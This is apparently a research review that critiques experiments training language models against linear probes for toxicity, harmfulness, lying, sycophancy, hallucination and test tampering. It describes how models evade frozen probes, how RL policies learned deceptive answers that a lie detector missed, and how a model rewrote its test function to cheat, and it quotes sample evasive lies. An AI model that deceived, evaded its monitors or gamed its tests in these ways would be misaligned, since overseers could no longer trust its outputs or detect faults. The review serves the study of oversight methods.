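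This calculation covers only the choice of prompts. Training is also random, and Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single seed and warn that their results are noisy. For training without the penalty, nominally a single condition, they report a toxicity rate of 0.38 in the main results and 0.40 in the appendix, a difference two thirds the size of the supposed effect. A stronger penalty doesn't clearly help either, since toxicity did not fall steadily in their ten-probe runs as λ rose from 1 to 1,000.

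The increase from 0.22 to 0.38 under plain fine-tuning is better supported, at about 2.5 standard errors. Even with the penalty, the final rate is about two standard errors above the starting rate. The experiment provides little evidence that the penalty changed the model's behavior, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect, because the confidence interval includes a reduction large enough to cancel the whole increase. The same probe was more useful for ranking answers in preference training, which reduced toxicity to 0.14.

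### Lower scores in the same order

The AUROCs follow the pattern expected from the gradient. Relative to plain fine-tuning, AUROC fell by 0.032 for the probe in the loss and by 0.010 for the held-out probes, but rose by 0.015 for the refitted probes. Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that the model learned to partially evade the training probe. These differences are also small, and the paper doesn't give the number of responses behind them. If there were 100 responses, about 35 of them toxic, an AUROC of 0.942 would have a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the training probe's fall. The refitted probes' gain may also be noise.

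They attribute the small fall to scores that dropped but mostly kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. They say only that they believe this, and they don't report the average scores or the accuracy at the old threshold, which would test it. The explanation is consistent with the set-up, because training only on toxic comments did nothing to keep the scores for harmless text where they were.

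A uniform shift would not change the AUROC, though, so it can explain why the fall was small but not why there was a fall. If the fall is real, the direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text must have changed a little as well. Wehner and Fritz also suggest this, saying that toxicity remains linearly separable along slightly different directions. Refitting changes both the threshold and the weights, so an AUROC of 0.973 for the refitted probes can't distinguish a shift from a change of direction.

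Whatever its cause, the damage was far smaller than in Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs. Depending on the set-up, a loss term can therefore leave a frozen probe nearly intact or nearly useless. The toxicity result on its own is weak evidence of re-encoding.

### A frozen harmfulness probe

The evasion is easier to see in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Libon and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct, two models that readily answer harmful requests. Abliteration removes the internal directions a model uses to refuse. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on answers from BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels, and gave every token the label of the answer it belonged to.

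Training lasted at most 50 updates. For each update, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scored the tokens of the answers. The penalty was a hinge loss, which falls linearly as a token's raw value moves toward the harmless side and is zero past a set margin. A KL penalty on a separate pool of 1,000 ordinary exchanges protected the model's general abilities. The probe's score entered as a loss and the gradient passed through the probe, though this wasn't supervised fine-tuning in the narrow sense because the model wrote the texts itself.

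Unlike in the toxicity experiment, no term in the loss rewarded the model for predicting harmful answers, and the KL penalty applied only to benign exchanges. The models still complied with harmful requests. With every kind of frozen probe that Libon and colleagues tried, the probe loss went to zero while the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark.

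A plot of the Llama model's activations shows them shifting across the fixed boundary within the first five updates, or 80 answers. Once the tokens are past the margin, the hinge loss and its gradient are zero, so only the KL penalty still influences the model. A fault can therefore survive, even if nothing rewards it, when the model's activations shift before its behavior improves.

For comparison, Libon and colleagues repeated the training in two other ways. In one, they refitted the same probe to the model's current activations after each update. In the other, they replaced the probe after each update with a new one fitted from scratch. The table gives the harmfulness of direct answers to ClearHarm, a set of requests used only for testing. It also gives the AUROC of a linear probe refitted at the best layer after training.

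| Model | Probe during training | StrongREJECT | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Starting model | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Replaced after each update | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, abliterated | Starting model | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, abliterated | Frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, abliterated | Continuously updated | 0.22 | 0.90 |
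| Llama 3 8B, abliterated | Replaced after each update | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The frozen probe had some effect on behavior, particularly in the Llama model. When the evaluation supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, that model scored 0.41, down from 0.72 before training. The size of the improvement is uncertain. A second evaluation of the same frozen-probe models, on 40 ClearHarm requests, gave 0.53 for Mistral, compared with 0.61 in the first evaluation, and 0.58 for Llama, compared with 0.53. The Llama model with the continuously updated probe scored 0.35, compared with 0.22 in the first evaluation. The order of the three methods was the same in both evaluations, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single score.

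DPO on 5,000 pairs of labelled answers, without a probe, took Mistral to 0.11 but left Llama at 0.59. Training against a frozen probe therefore did much worse than DPO on Mistral and about as poorly on Llama.

A more complicated frozen probe didn't help. Libon and colleagues also tried a set of 16 linear boundaries, which they call a polytope, applied after a nonlinear transformation of the activations. Text counts as harmless only if its transformed activations fall on the right side of all 16. The frozen version left the StrongREJECT scores at 0.67 for Mistral and 0.63 for Llama, slightly worse than the single linear probe. The continuously updated version lowered them to 0.01 and 0.05, so the detector was usable as a training signal, and the failure came from holding it fixed.

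*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same result for frozen probes, but it appears to describe an earlier version of the same experiments, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### Why updating the probe changes the result

When the probe is updated, its boundary follows the activations. A shift that brought the loss to zero at one step no longer does so at the next, so the gradient returns. The model has to keep changing, which may eventually disrupt whatever produces the harmful answers. Libon and colleagues show that the updated probes track the moving representation, but they don't show that this disruption occurs. It would fit the large amount of disrupted text their models produced.

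Over training, the weight vectors of the updated and replaced probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions. Part of that angle may come from the fitting itself rather than from a reorganization of the concept. Wehner and Fritz fitted all their toxicity probes on one unchanged model, and the probes still typically differed by about 76 degrees. Their model and data were different, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a large angle between two probes doesn't prove that the representation has rotated by as much. Comparing the accuracy of old and new probes on the same texts gives better evidence.

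The choice of loss function seems to matter less. Cross-entropy still applies a small gradient to tokens that are already safe, but in tests with updated probes, it and the hinge loss gave very similar combinations of harmfulness and general ability.

Little of the improvement in behavior came from explicit refusals, which made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests at the selected checkpoints with continuously updated probes. Besides producing the disrupted text, the models redirected requests toward something benign or wrote answers that looked compliant but contained nothing usable, such as a program with the important part missing. A penalty on activations specifies which internal states the model should avoid, but not what a good answer would be.

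Because these models barely relied on refusals, a new round of abliteration had little effect on them. It changed the harmfulness scores of the models with continuously updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07, while it raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. Further fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations, however, raised the score of one Llama model trained against an updated polytope from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model stayed at 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest that the new training may override the small set of added weights that hold their method's changes, but they didn't test this. Either way, a low score right after probe training doesn't show that the change will last.

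In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against continuously updated dishonesty probes at 16 layers. Honesty on 100 items from the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes and to 0.75 with the best polytope. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often challenged false premises that it would previously have accepted. For example, when asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and secret memos, while a probe-trained version objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

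These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers picked the training step with the highest MASK score and then reported that same score. The highest of up to 30 noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance. For harmfulness, they avoided this by choosing the step on JailbreakBench and testing on ClearHarm. The honesty results also come from updated probes, so they don't show that training with a frozen dishonesty probe would make a model more honest.

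### Earlier work on removing attributes from text classifiers

Several years earlier, fairness researchers had seen a similar gap between the probe used in training and a newly fitted one. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained neural networks to classify tweets while trying to keep attributes of the author, such as race, gender or age, out of the networks' internal representations. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the attribute from the representation, and the main network was penalized when the adversary succeeded.

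By the end of training, the adversary predicted the attribute no better than chance. But the finished representations still contained information about it, since a new classifier that Elazar and Goldberg fitted on them did substantially better than chance.

Elazar and Goldberg's adversary kept learning alongside the network, as Libon and colleagues' updated probes did, and the network still kept information that the adversary missed. A frozen probe is easier to evade because its boundary never moves. Elazar and Goldberg wanted to remove the attribute, so a successful refit meant their method had failed. But when a model is trained against a harmfulness probe, a successful refit can be welcome, because the model may need to recognize harmful requests to handle them well, and developers can keep monitoring it. In that setting, the method fails if the model still acts harmfully.

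Later work on concept removal tried to deal with the redundancy. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear classifier, projected its direction out of the representations, and repeated this with new classifiers until none of them worked. In the two-dimensional example, if the first classifier reads only the first coordinate, the first round removes that coordinate and the second round removes the other. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula that provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept, though a nonlinear classifier may still detect it.

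Both methods edit the representations directly, so the network cannot move the concept elsewhere during the edit, as it can when a penalty is part of its training loss. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that even a classifier that is accurate at the start may rely on features that merely correlate with the concept. Removing what it detects can then leave part of the concept in place and damage features that the network needs for its task.

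In the toxicity and harmfulness experiments, a refitted linear probe could always recover the concept, but this does not hold in every case. One toy network needed a certain feature to do its task. Training it against a regularly refitted probe made the feature hard for new linear probes to detect at the probed layer, although the network still used it.

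## Preference training with labels from a probe

A probe can also influence training by helping to decide which of two answers a model should prefer. Because no gradient passes through the probe, the labels can reward text that evades it, but not a change in how the model represents the same text. The probe usually detects a fault, but it can also detect preference. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses linear probes to extend existing preference labels to more data. In experiments on toxicity, lying and sycophancy, behavior mostly improved. The main exception was a case where a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to tell lies that an insensitive probe missed.

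### Choosing among five answers

Wehner and Fritz reused the small Gemma model and the layer 20 probe from their loss experiment. For each of 10,000 toxic comments, they paired the answers with the lowest and highest probe scores out of five, then ran DPO on 70% of the pairs. They repeated this with the average score of ten probes, and again with a text classifier in place of the probe.

| Measure after training | Text classifier | One probe | Ten probes |
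|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses (0.23 before training) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| AUROC, probes that chose the labels | – | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| AUROC, held-out probes | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| AUROC, refitted probes | 0.770 | 0.926 | 0.992 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 37.18 | 37.03 | 36.91 |

The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and one training run per condition. If the samples are independent, the fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is about 1.7 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 20 percentage points to an increase of 2. The run with ten probes also reduced toxicity, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The difference between 0.14 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance.

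The comparison also favors the text classifier, because the same classifier measured toxicity at the end. Training on its labels could have taught the model to write answers whose toxicity the classifier underestimates. With a different measure of toxicity, the gap between the two methods might have been smaller or reversed.

Some pairs can't have taught the model much about toxicity. If each of the five answers had an independent 23% chance of being toxic, 27% of the prompts would have had no toxic answer. The true share is probably higher, because some comments provoke toxic replies more than others. For those prompts, the probe ranked five harmless answers, and DPO trained the model on whatever distinguished them.

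### Why classifier labels seemed to do more damage

Wehner and Fritz were surprised by the AUROCs, which showed that toxicity was easier to detect after training on the probe's labels than after training on the classifier's labels, even with newly fitted probes. They suggest that with probe labels, the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected answers by the features the probe uses, so training favors preserving those features. With classifier labels, they argue, the model has no access to the representations behind the judgments.

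But the model doesn't see them with probe labels either, and if the probe and the classifier choose the same two answers, the DPO update is identical. The hypothesis therefore depends on the pairs where they disagree. For those pairs, the probe's choice depends on something layer 20 already represents along a single direction, and the model might learn the preference by using that direction more. This is plausible, but Wehner and Fritz didn't report how often the two labelers agreed or test the mechanism.

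Chance is a simpler explanation. The sample size for the AUROCs is again unknown. If they were computed on the same 100 responses as the toxicity rates, they rest on only 11 toxic responses from the classifier-trained model and 14 from the probe-trained model. The standard errors of the refitted AUROCs would then be about 0.09 for the classifier-trained model (0.770) and 0.05 for the probe-trained model (0.926), so the gap between them would be about 1.6 standard errors. The gap for held-out probes would be less than one standard error. Only the gap between the classifier (0.770) and ten probes (0.992), at about 2.5 standard errors, would be hard to dismiss as sampling error. That comparison also rests on a single run of each.

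A new probe is also harder to fit when few responses are toxic. If the refit used 500 responses, as the original probes did, about 55 were toxic after classifier training and 70 after probe training, compared with 115 before training. That could lower both AUROCs, though the difference between 55 and 70 seems too small to explain much of the gap between them.

The labels may also have become less reliable. The AUROC is computed using the text classifier's toxicity labels. After the model is trained to lower the classifier's score, more of the responses still labeled toxic may score just above the cutoff, where the classifier makes the most mistakes. A probe would then match the labels less often, even if the model represented toxicity exactly as before.

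Running all the trained models on one fixed set of labelled texts would remove most of these problems. Without that test, the results give little reason to conclude that probe labels protect a representation. They do suggest that one round of DPO did little harm to the probe that supplied the labels, which still had an AUROC of 0.977.

### A lie detector that allocates careful checking

Toxicity is easy to judge from text, so a probe adds little there. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where deceptive answers may fool the people labeling them. They built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 conversations simulated by large language models. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that the facts directly contradict. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content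 to minors, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) uses a probe to decide which answers get careful labeling. The probe is a logistic regression fitted on 5% of the conversations, using the last token's activations at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scores the answers in the other conversations set aside for training. An expensive labeler who recognizes lies reviews the answers the probe flags, and a cheap labeler who prefers a convincing lie to the truth judges the rest.

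Cundy and Gleave simulated both labelers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the probe misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it flags. With R_t as the reward for the truthful answer and R_d as the reward for the deceptive one, the labelers prefer the truthful answer with probability

P = exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d)).

This makes a missed lie the preferred answer 73% of the time. For a flagged lie, the formula gives 12%. Cundy and Gleave print 5%, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same rewards, gives the correct figure.

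Let t be the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies that it flags. A lie chosen without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. This exceeds the reward of 1 for the truth only if t is below one third. At a true positive rate of 57%, such a lie earns an average of 0.29. A policy that still lies most of the time must be producing lies that the detector is unusually likely to miss.

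The method saves labor only when lies are fairly rare. Half the answers in DolusChat are lies, so a detector with a true positive rate of 80% sends about 40% of all answers to the expensive labeler. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that checking that many answers at random would also remove the incentive to lie. If only one answer in ten were a lie, the method could work with a detector fitted on 300 labelled lies and about 18,000 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. Assigning those labels at random would leave the average lie with a reward of about 1.5, so the model would still have an incentive to lie.

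### Detector accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

After labeling, Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers to obtain a reference model. They then either ran DPO on the labeled pairs or trained a separate reward model on them and used its scores for GRPO. Since the detector is not used after labeling, GRPO can exploit the detector's mistakes only to the extent that the reward model has learned them.

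The GRPO policy lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The original Llama model lied in 22%, so the same method could reduce lying considerably or greatly increase it. Deception rose abruptly as the detector's true positive rate fell. Cundy and Gleave report deception rates above 85% once the true positive rate falls below about 75%, although they put the switch for the same reward model nearer 60% in an appendix.

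The number of missed lies helps explain this pattern. With 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 60% of lies leaves 23,400 that the labels mostly reward, while one that catches 99% leaves 585. When there are few missed lies, a reward model has trouble learning what they have in common. Cundy and Gleave checked this with a second type of reward model, trained directly on the three reward values. It recognized about 70% of missed lies when the detector caught around 60%, but only 35% when the detector caught 88%.

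The policy stayed honest partly because the reward model was too weak to learn which lies the detector missed. With the ordinary reward model, the policy became honest once the detector caught about 60% of lies. With the second type, which had better information about the lies the detector missed, that threshold rose to about 75%. A more capable reward model could therefore make a given detector less safe.

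Recognition alone doesn't explain the jump in deception, as Cundy and Gleave also note. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the second reward model recognized rose only from 35% to 55%, but deception rose from about 25% to 90%. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning favors whichever answer scores highest. Once the policy produces a kind of lie that reliably scores higher than the truth, it can use that kind for most questions, even if the reward model still underrates many other lies.

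The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a true positive rate of about 70%, a weak penalty (β below 0.05) led to policies in which around 90% of answers were undetected lies. Deception fell toward zero as β increased. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, changing β had much less effect.

By a rough calculation, at the default β of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between a missed lie and the truth would multiply the odds of such lies by e^10, or about 22,000, in the best policy under the penalty. The penalty alone is far too weak to prevent this, so the honest result with the better detector must depend largely on the reward model's failure to identify missed lies, which is also Cundy and Gleave's explanation.

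At the other extreme, with β at 0.001, the answers degenerated into a template with a remark about responding with caution followed by a vague "initial report". A developer reading them would notice this at once. The lies at the default β were more varied and fluent, so they were harder to spot.

DPO gave deception rates below 25% at the detector true positive rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, and changing β made no significant difference. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the deception rate was 15%. These rates are lower than when GRPO failed, but the starting model lied in 22% of its answers, so the upper end of DPO's range is no improvement.

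Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO trained on two prewritten answers per question and never sampled its own, so it had little chance to find lies the detector missed. GRPO sampled eight answers per question and received a score for each. If the DPO policy had lied as often as the labels preferred lies, its lying rate would have been 23% at a true positive rate of 82%, so it was not tailoring its lies to the detector.

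Exploration is a convincing explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the GRPO runs also used a reward model, a different loss and a different amount of training. A better test would be to run DPO in rounds, sampling and labeling new answers from the current model each time. In the toxicity experiment, DPO did use the model's own answers, but they were all sampled before training, so the data couldn't include new ways of getting a low score that emerged during training.

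### How the lies got past the detector

In Cundy and Gleave's main results, the trained policies evaded the probe through what they wrote. Cundy and Gleave labelled prewritten answers with a probe on the original model's activations. They also scored the trained policies' answers by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in how the policies represent text internally cannot have caused the low scores.

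In one example conversation, a museum exhibit claims that a company will reach an environmental target, and the context states that the AI system made up the claim. A user asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The dataset's deceptive answer, a plain yes, gets a lie score of 0.99999. One answer sampled from a GRPO policy calls the target part of the company's "verified corporate strategies," adds that no independent verification is needed, and scores 0.0006. Another, which says directly that the exhibit uses verified data, scores 0.12.

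The sample with the lowest score, about 0.000002, states that nobody has verified the claims but still describes them as the company's publicly reported goals. It counts as deceptive because the context contradicts that description, though it answers the user's question truthfully. At least some of the evasion therefore involved milder deception as well as better wording. Three samples are too few to show how common this was.

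Wording alone can also lower the score. Cundy and Gleave wrote a false answer by hand using words common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately", and its score dropped to 0.07. In the follow-up, nearly all the answers from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately". Many of them were truthful, so Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model had learned to open this way as a shortcut to high rewards, whatever the content.

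In Cundy and Gleave's run with 93% deception, the detector scored almost all of the evasive policy's lies below the threshold used for labeling, but it still scored many of them well above truthful answers. This fits the incentive, since a lie just below the threshold earned as much as one with a score near zero. A lower threshold would catch many of these lies but would also produce more false alarms.

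Training could still make the policy re-encode the signal for lying as a side effect. Cundy and Gleave plotted the probe's scores on the policies' own activations for 100 prompts, but they didn't refit the probe, so a difference from the original model's scores could be ordinary drift. Hollinsworth and colleagues did refit the probe on the trained policies' activations, and the measured rates of undetected deception stayed the same within the variation between runs. If the policies had moved the signal to another direction, the new probe should have caught more of the lies. It apparently didn't, which supports the view that the lies went undetected because of the text the policies wrote.

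### Results in larger models

The follow-up extended SOLiD from models with 1 billion parameters to one with 405 billion. Because a fixed β allows larger changes in some models than in others, Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to keep every policy at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

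Those percentages may include lies that the training detector would have caught. To compare runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, even when the lower threshold used in training would have flagged it. The percentages may also include truthful answers that the judge, GPT-4o, misread as lies, since it agreed with human labels only 86% of the time.

Larger models became more honest even though their reward models were more inclined to prefer missed lies to honest answers when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. Larger reference models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL limit kept the policies near them. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's deception and the reward model's preference for missed lies predicted the final deception rate about equally well. This is a correlation, and the 405-billion-parameter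 results at each setting come from single runs, so the favorable trend might not continue with more training or a looser KL limit.

The experiments also included a variant called SOLiD-Defer, which treats every flagged answer as bad without sending it to the expensive labeler. It is closer to Wehner and Fritz's design because the probe's mistakes go directly into the preferences. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, which they attribute to truthful answers flagged by mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such problem. Undetected deception in that range was roughly 10 to 20%, about the same as with the full method.

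False alarms become much more common when the detector's training data don't match the answers being labelled. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, among detectors set to catch 90% of lies, one fitted on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama answers, while one fitted on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. Detectors fitted on the MASK honesty benchmark flagged between 43% and 67% of truthful answers in Qwen models. A mismatch between prewritten answers and a model's own answers also led detectors set to catch a large share of lies to flag more than half of truthful answers in an 8-billion-parameter model.

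Another limitation of DolusChat is that each conversation contains the facts needed to expose the lie, so a language model can find it by reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such a monitor to do better than a probe. The experiments show how training responds to a flawed detector, but not how well a probe would work on lies that the text doesn't expose, where it would be most useful.

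### A sycophancy probe on the reward model

An earlier experiment placed the probe in the network that scores answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They fitted a linear probe on a reward model's activations, using about 400 labelled examples, and changed the reward to

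R̂ = R − λS,

where R is the original reward and S is the probe's raw sycophancy score. They chose λ so that typical variation in the penalty was three quarters as large as typical variation in the reward.

Papadatos and Freedman used this reward for best-of-N sampling and did not train a language model on it. They had OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. In each prompt, a user asked for comments on a poem, and in some the user also said they liked or disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than when the user had given no opinion. Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy as the difference between how often GPT-4 judged the comments more positive for liked poems and for disliked poems. A general change in tone would affect both rates and largely cancel out.

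In a test on 300 poems with the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more answers widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the adjusted one. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further. Because the judge was independent, this is reasonable evidence of a behavior change. But the test was similar to the probe's training data, which included comments on other poems with the user's opinion attached. Papadatos and Freedman also left the effect on answer quality to future work.

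Re-encoding was impossible here because neither network's weights changed during the selection. It would also bring no advantage if someone trained OpenChat by reinforcement learning on the same reward. The probe reads the activations of UltraRM, which has its own weights, so re-encoding or drift in OpenChat's representations could affect the score only through the text OpenChat writes. This holds only while the reward model stays fixed.

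Text that evades the probe would still be possible, but best-of-N sampling limits how much more common it can become. Selecting one answer from 32 can make any given answer at most 32 times as likely. If flattery that the probe misses made up one in 10,000 answers, it could rise to at most 0.32%. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, so the success of best-of-N sampling doesn't show that the same reward would remain reliable under longer training.

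Probing a separate network also loses some of the appeal of probes, because the probe can't read the policy's own representations. UltraRM's activations may reveal that an answer is flattering, but they can't show whether OpenChat internally represented a different opinion of the poem while writing that answer. Cundy and Gleave's detector is less limited because it reads the model the policy started from, but it would still miss anything that only the trained policy represents.

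## Reinforcement learning with the probe score as reward

Reinforcement learning that uses a probe's score as the reward, or subtracts it from the reward, has produced results ranging from a modest reduction in false claims to a collapse in accuracy. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the model could easily find an honest answer that earned a high reward, and whether some dishonest answer earned just as much.

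### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The most favorable result comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells tools for inspecting and training models. Prasad and colleagues trained the chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with its own hallucinations (false claims stated as fact). Their prompts came from LongFact++, which has about 20,000 questions requiring long factual answers in fields such as medicine, history and law.

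The method uses four probes, all fitted to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web. A localization probe marks each piece of text that makes a checkable claim, and a classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false, with an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. When that estimate is high, the model receives the claim again in a separate context. It decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short text accordingly. A retraction probe or a correction probe then grades the text. Retractions and corrections need separate probes because a good retraction only has to withdraw the specific error, while a good correction must also supply a true replacement.

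The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by two ratings from the starting model, which reads the text and rates how legible it is and how well it stays on topic. A high probe grade therefore produces little reward if the text is unreadable or irrelevant. Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, since they expected retractions to be easier to learn. They trained for 360 updates with a policy-gradient method, and every reward came from a frozen-copy reading.

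The probes seem to have judged the quality of corrections well. In a test without training, Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 corrections per false claim from the original model and selected among them using either the probes or the model's own written ratings. The corrections selected with the probes were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations therefore contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from the model's written ratings.

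### What the 58% reduction includes

Prasad and colleagues' main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. This figure is for a whole system, in which probes check the trained model's text as the model writes it, the model samples 32 versions of each correction, and the reward probes help pick one to insert into the answer.

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
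| Trained model, corrections kept out of the answer | 31% |
| Original model with monitoring and inserted corrections | about 31% |
| Trained model, inserted corrections, best of 32 | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that follows. A model that has just withdrawn a false date is less likely to build further claims on it, and may also become more cautious generally. About 13 points come from repairing the flagged claims, and the remaining 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.

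Training accounts for less than half of the total. The original model already achieved about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, as Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge in Goodfire's announcement. Training and best-of-32 sampling together account for the remaining 27 points.

The 10% is the relevant figure for whether training against a probe changes behavior, because it needs no probe while the model is writing. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the 10% doesn't come from saying less. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall quality seems to have stayed the same. Scores on standard benchmarks also changed little, apart from a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

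Gemini was only a partly independent judge, since it both supplied the probes' labels and measured the final hallucination rate. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces but doesn't remove this concern. Still, the share of corrections that Gemini judged successful rose during training, with most of the gain in the first 300 updates. If the model had mainly been learning to write text that the probes overrated, this share should have stalled or fallen as the reward rose. The result is therefore reasonable evidence of a small behavior change.

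The complete system also leaves many errors in place. It detected 56% of the false claims that the trained model wrote. The model corrected 22% of the detected claims, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it corrected or retracted about a third of all its false claims.

### Why the surviving probes don't settle the question of re-encoding

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They had the probes choose among 32 corrections, first using activations from the original model and then using activations from the trained one. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same with both. The monitoring probes also remained useful on the trained model. With corrections inserted into the answers, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false.

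The comparison of the reward probes used a single training run and tested only how the probes ranked corrections, so it would not have detected a uniform shift in their scores. In that run, 360 updates on this task caused little drift that affected the rankings.

Goodfire's announcement makes the stronger claim that changing behavior turned out to be far easier than changing representations. The experiment couldn't test this because every reward was computed from the original model's activations, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect the reward for a given text. The probes still worked after training, but that is little evidence of what would happen under live reading, where a change in the activations can raise the reward. Testing the claim would require repeating the training with live reading and comparing the results.

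Policy-gradient training passes no gradient through the probes, whether they read the model being trained or a frozen copy of it. The announcement, however, also gives the frozen copy as the reason that no gradient could flow through them.

The paper more cautiously concludes that learning the behavior was easier than evading the probe in this case, and that this could change with more training. This is a fair claim about evasive text, because the model could have earned reward by finding wording that the probes scored too highly.

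In 2026, Goodfire reported reproducing the method on Silico, its platform for training language models, when it announced the platform's private beta. This suggests that the method works more than once, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Goodfire developed the method and reproduced it to introduce a product.

### Penalizing a model for tampering with its tests

In many tasks, developers can reward the right result, but the model may get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. A probe can supply a penalty for cheating on top of the task reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested this in *Steering RL Training* on programming problems with a deliberate loophole.

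The model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for a program that passed its tests and 0.5 points for correct formatting. It could exploit a loophole by replacing the function that ran the tests with its own, so that a wrong program would pass. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model tried to exploit it in only 0.09% of answers. Without any countermeasure, the model found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models cheated in 79% of their answers on test problems.

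The probe was a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.99 on this kind of cheating. It was fitted on answers from models that had already learned to exploit such loopholes, an advantage a developer might not have. During training, flagged answers lost 3 points, as much as a passing program earned.

With this penalty, the model did not learn to cheat in any of three runs. Each run produced 51,200 answers, with at most ten attempts to cheat and at most three successes. At the starting model's rate of 0.09%, each run would have had about 46 attempts, so the penalty seems to have made cheating rarer than it was before training.

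Three runs are a small sample. If the model had a 63% chance of learning to cheat in each run, three runs without cheating would still occur about one time in twenty.

The probe classified only 80% of the answers correctly during training, yet it did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, under which one run in three learned to cheat. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected precursors of cheating. A simpler possibility is that the probe missed fewer cheating answers than the monitor, which missed one in ten. When almost no answers involve cheating, nearly all of a probe's mistakes must be false alarms. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the probe flagged about a fifth of the honest answers, and is almost no evidence of how much cheating it would have caught.

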